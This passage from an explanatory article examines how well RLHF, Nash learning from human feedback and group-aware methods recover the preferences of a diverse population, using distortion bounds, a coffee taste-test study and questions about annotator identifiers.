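Ge and colleagues' model avoids this problem by assuming that every arrow on the compass has the same length and that the system can ask about east and west as well as north and south. Someone who barely cares about north versus south must therefore care a lot about east versus west, whereas 80% of the population above barely care about anything on the list. Suppose 40% of people point north and 60% point just south of east. Only 40% prefer north to south, the same as if the 60% pointed due south. But the average arrow has a northward part of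 about 0.34 in the first case and −0.2 in the second, and an east–west comparison can tell the two cases apart.

The system must therefore be able to choose its questions. Ge and colleagues note that with a fixed set of people and comparisons, even full rankings can't guarantee a response within a constant factor of the best average utility. They also treat learning from a restricted set of questions as an open problem. A language model may be unable to produce two responses that differ in exactly the required direction.

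Giving every arrow the same length is also a value judgment. If some people care more than others, the method still finds the response that would be best if everyone cared equally.

### How much average utility a method can lose

When the best response is impossible to identify, a system can still aim for one that is nearly optimal. Gölz and colleagues apply the idea of distortion to training methods, comparing the average utility a trained model achieves with the highest it could have achieved. They prove that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

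(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many responses. For large β, this is about half of β. The example with 100 responses comes close, with a ratio of 2.48 at β = 5.

| β | Chance of picking utility 1 over utility 0 | Best distortion any method can guarantee | Proven limit for RLHF with no penalty for moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
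| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable answers make the guarantee worse. When choices are noisy, a person with a weak preference often picks the response they like less, so win rates carry some information about how strongly people feel. As β grows, people pick their preferred response almost every time and this information disappears. This is why Borda has unlimited distortion for exact rankings but not when choices are noisy.

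Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It sets up a game between two versions of the language model, rather than giving each response a reward. A version wins when people prefer its response. Training looks for a Nash equilibrium, where neither version can do better by changing its behaviour. On average, the resulting model wins at least as often as it loses against any other way of choosing responses.

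For a fixed list of responses, this is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. If there is a Condorcet winner, the rule always chooses it. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 65% to 35%, the rule picks each of them a third of the time.

The guarantee follows from a limit on how often one response can beat another, given their utilities. If a response has utility u for someone and its rival has utility v, its chance of winning minus its chance of losing is at most (β/2)u − cv, where c = (1 − e^(−β))/(1 + e^(−β)). Let U be the average utility of the Nash result and V the highest average utility any result can have. The Nash result wins at least as often as it loses against the result that achieves V, so (β/2)U − cV is at least zero. Therefore V/U is at most β/(2c), which is the formula above.

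This proof still works when the trained model must stay close to the original one, as long as V is the best that a model within the same distance could achieve. The proof covers only the average over the model's random choices. Exact copies of a response don't affect the Nash result, but near-copies can.

RLHF has weaker guarantees. With no penalty for moving away from the original model, its distortion is at least about β when β is large, which is twice the best possible. When the model must stay close to the original, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

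Gölz and colleagues show this with an example of three responses, to which we have added numbers. Suppose β is 10 and one person in 2,000 assigns a utility of 1 to b and 0 to both a and c. Everyone else assigns utilities of 1 to c, 0.1 to a and 0 to b. The developers draw c for comparisons 5,000 times as often as either a or b, so nearly all the evidence about a and b comes from comparisons with c. Response b wins 0.055% of its comparisons with c and a wins 0.037%, so b gets a higher reward than a.

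If the original model almost never produces c, and the limit on how far training can move the model prevents that from changing, RLHF can only shift probability between a and b. It favours b, although a's average utility is 200 times b's. The example relies on an extreme mismatch between the responses people compare and those the model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

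The same reasoning applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley-Terry scores to users' choices between two anonymous models. Gölz and colleagues warn that its top-ranked model could have much lower average utility than another model on the list. They also worry that the leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the scores depend on which models people compare.

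### Three-way choices and response times

Gölz and colleagues prove that the lower bound on distortion for RLHF and Nash learning stays the same however many comparisons each person makes, because both methods use only the totals for each pair. To get below this bound, a method has to track which answers came from the same person or use a different kind of question.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies questions with three responses. It assumes that utilities are normally distributed across people and can be correlated between responses. If all three responses have the same average utility and the same variance, people split 50–50 on every pair, whatever the correlations.

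| How utilities vary across people | Best of three: a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three vary independently | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| a and b nearly always have the same utility, c varies independently | 25% | 25% | 50% |

In the second population, someone who likes a will probably like b, which helps a system tailor its responses to that person. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that pairwise choices can never determine the correlations under this model, while best-of-three choices determine them, apart from shifts and rescaling that don't affect anyone's choices. They also report that best-of-three data improved personalisation on several real datasets.

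Systems can sometimes collect more information without asking another question. Halpern and colleagues' survey cites work that uses the time people take to choose as a sign of how strongly they feel. A quick answer may mean a clear preference, but the time also depends on how fast people read and how long the responses they are comparing are.

### Tests on human ratings

Measuring how much utility a method loses requires knowing people's utilities, which ordinary comparison data doesn't contain. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in a public taste test. They treated the ratings as utilities, used them to generate one training comparison per person, and tested the results on other people's ratings.

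Brodkey and colleagues' own method uses information about each user, such as age or coffee expertise, to give different groups different lotteries over the coffees. It still needs only one comparison per person. In the main test, people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, with ties broken at random. They also ran the test on AI-generated data, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen kinds of people and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" as each of them. The table shows the distortion for the worst-off group, measured against the best single lottery for that group.

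| Method | Coffee ratings | AI-generated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Brodkey and colleagues' method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same method without group information | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

On the coffee ratings, the two methods that treated everyone alike raised average utility for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. The worst-off group did better with no training. These losses are small compared with the theoretical worst-case bound, which is infinite when people never choose the option they like less. Group information still helped when Brodkey and colleagues added noise to the choices. At β = 4, their method had a distortion of 1.09, compared with 1.27 for Nash learning.

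Brodkey and colleagues prove that their method matches the optimal bound for every group at once, even when groups overlap. The number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population. If the people in a group share a favourite that the model is free to choose every time, the distortion for that group approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the method can't improve on Gölz and colleagues' bound.

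The coffee study is a limited test of AI training. It has only four options, while an AI can produce countless responses, and Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly by looking at a separate sample of the same data. The Pew analysis used survey answers. Neither study used annotators' own choices between AI responses, which may be less consistent than choices calculated from ratings.

### Keeping track of who answered

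Many of these improvements require annotator identifiers, which most preference datasets lack. One exception is PRISM, a 2024 dataset that links each participant's ratings of AI responses to their survey answers. Companies whose users have accounts may also know a user's settings and earlier conversations when the model responds.

A random code for each annotator would be enough to link one person's answers without using names, although a long record of someone's choices might still reveal who they are. Shirali and colleagues show that even two labels from the same person allow an approximate correction to DPO, which brings its result closer to the highest average utility.

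An exact correction is harder. If every type of user judges every pair, Shirali and colleagues can train a language model directly towards the highest average utility, but only from the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no direct method that also uses the other pairs is guaranteed to reach the right result, however much data it has. To learn from disagreements as well, developers would have to train a separate reward model for each type of user and average the rewards, which takes more computation and storage.
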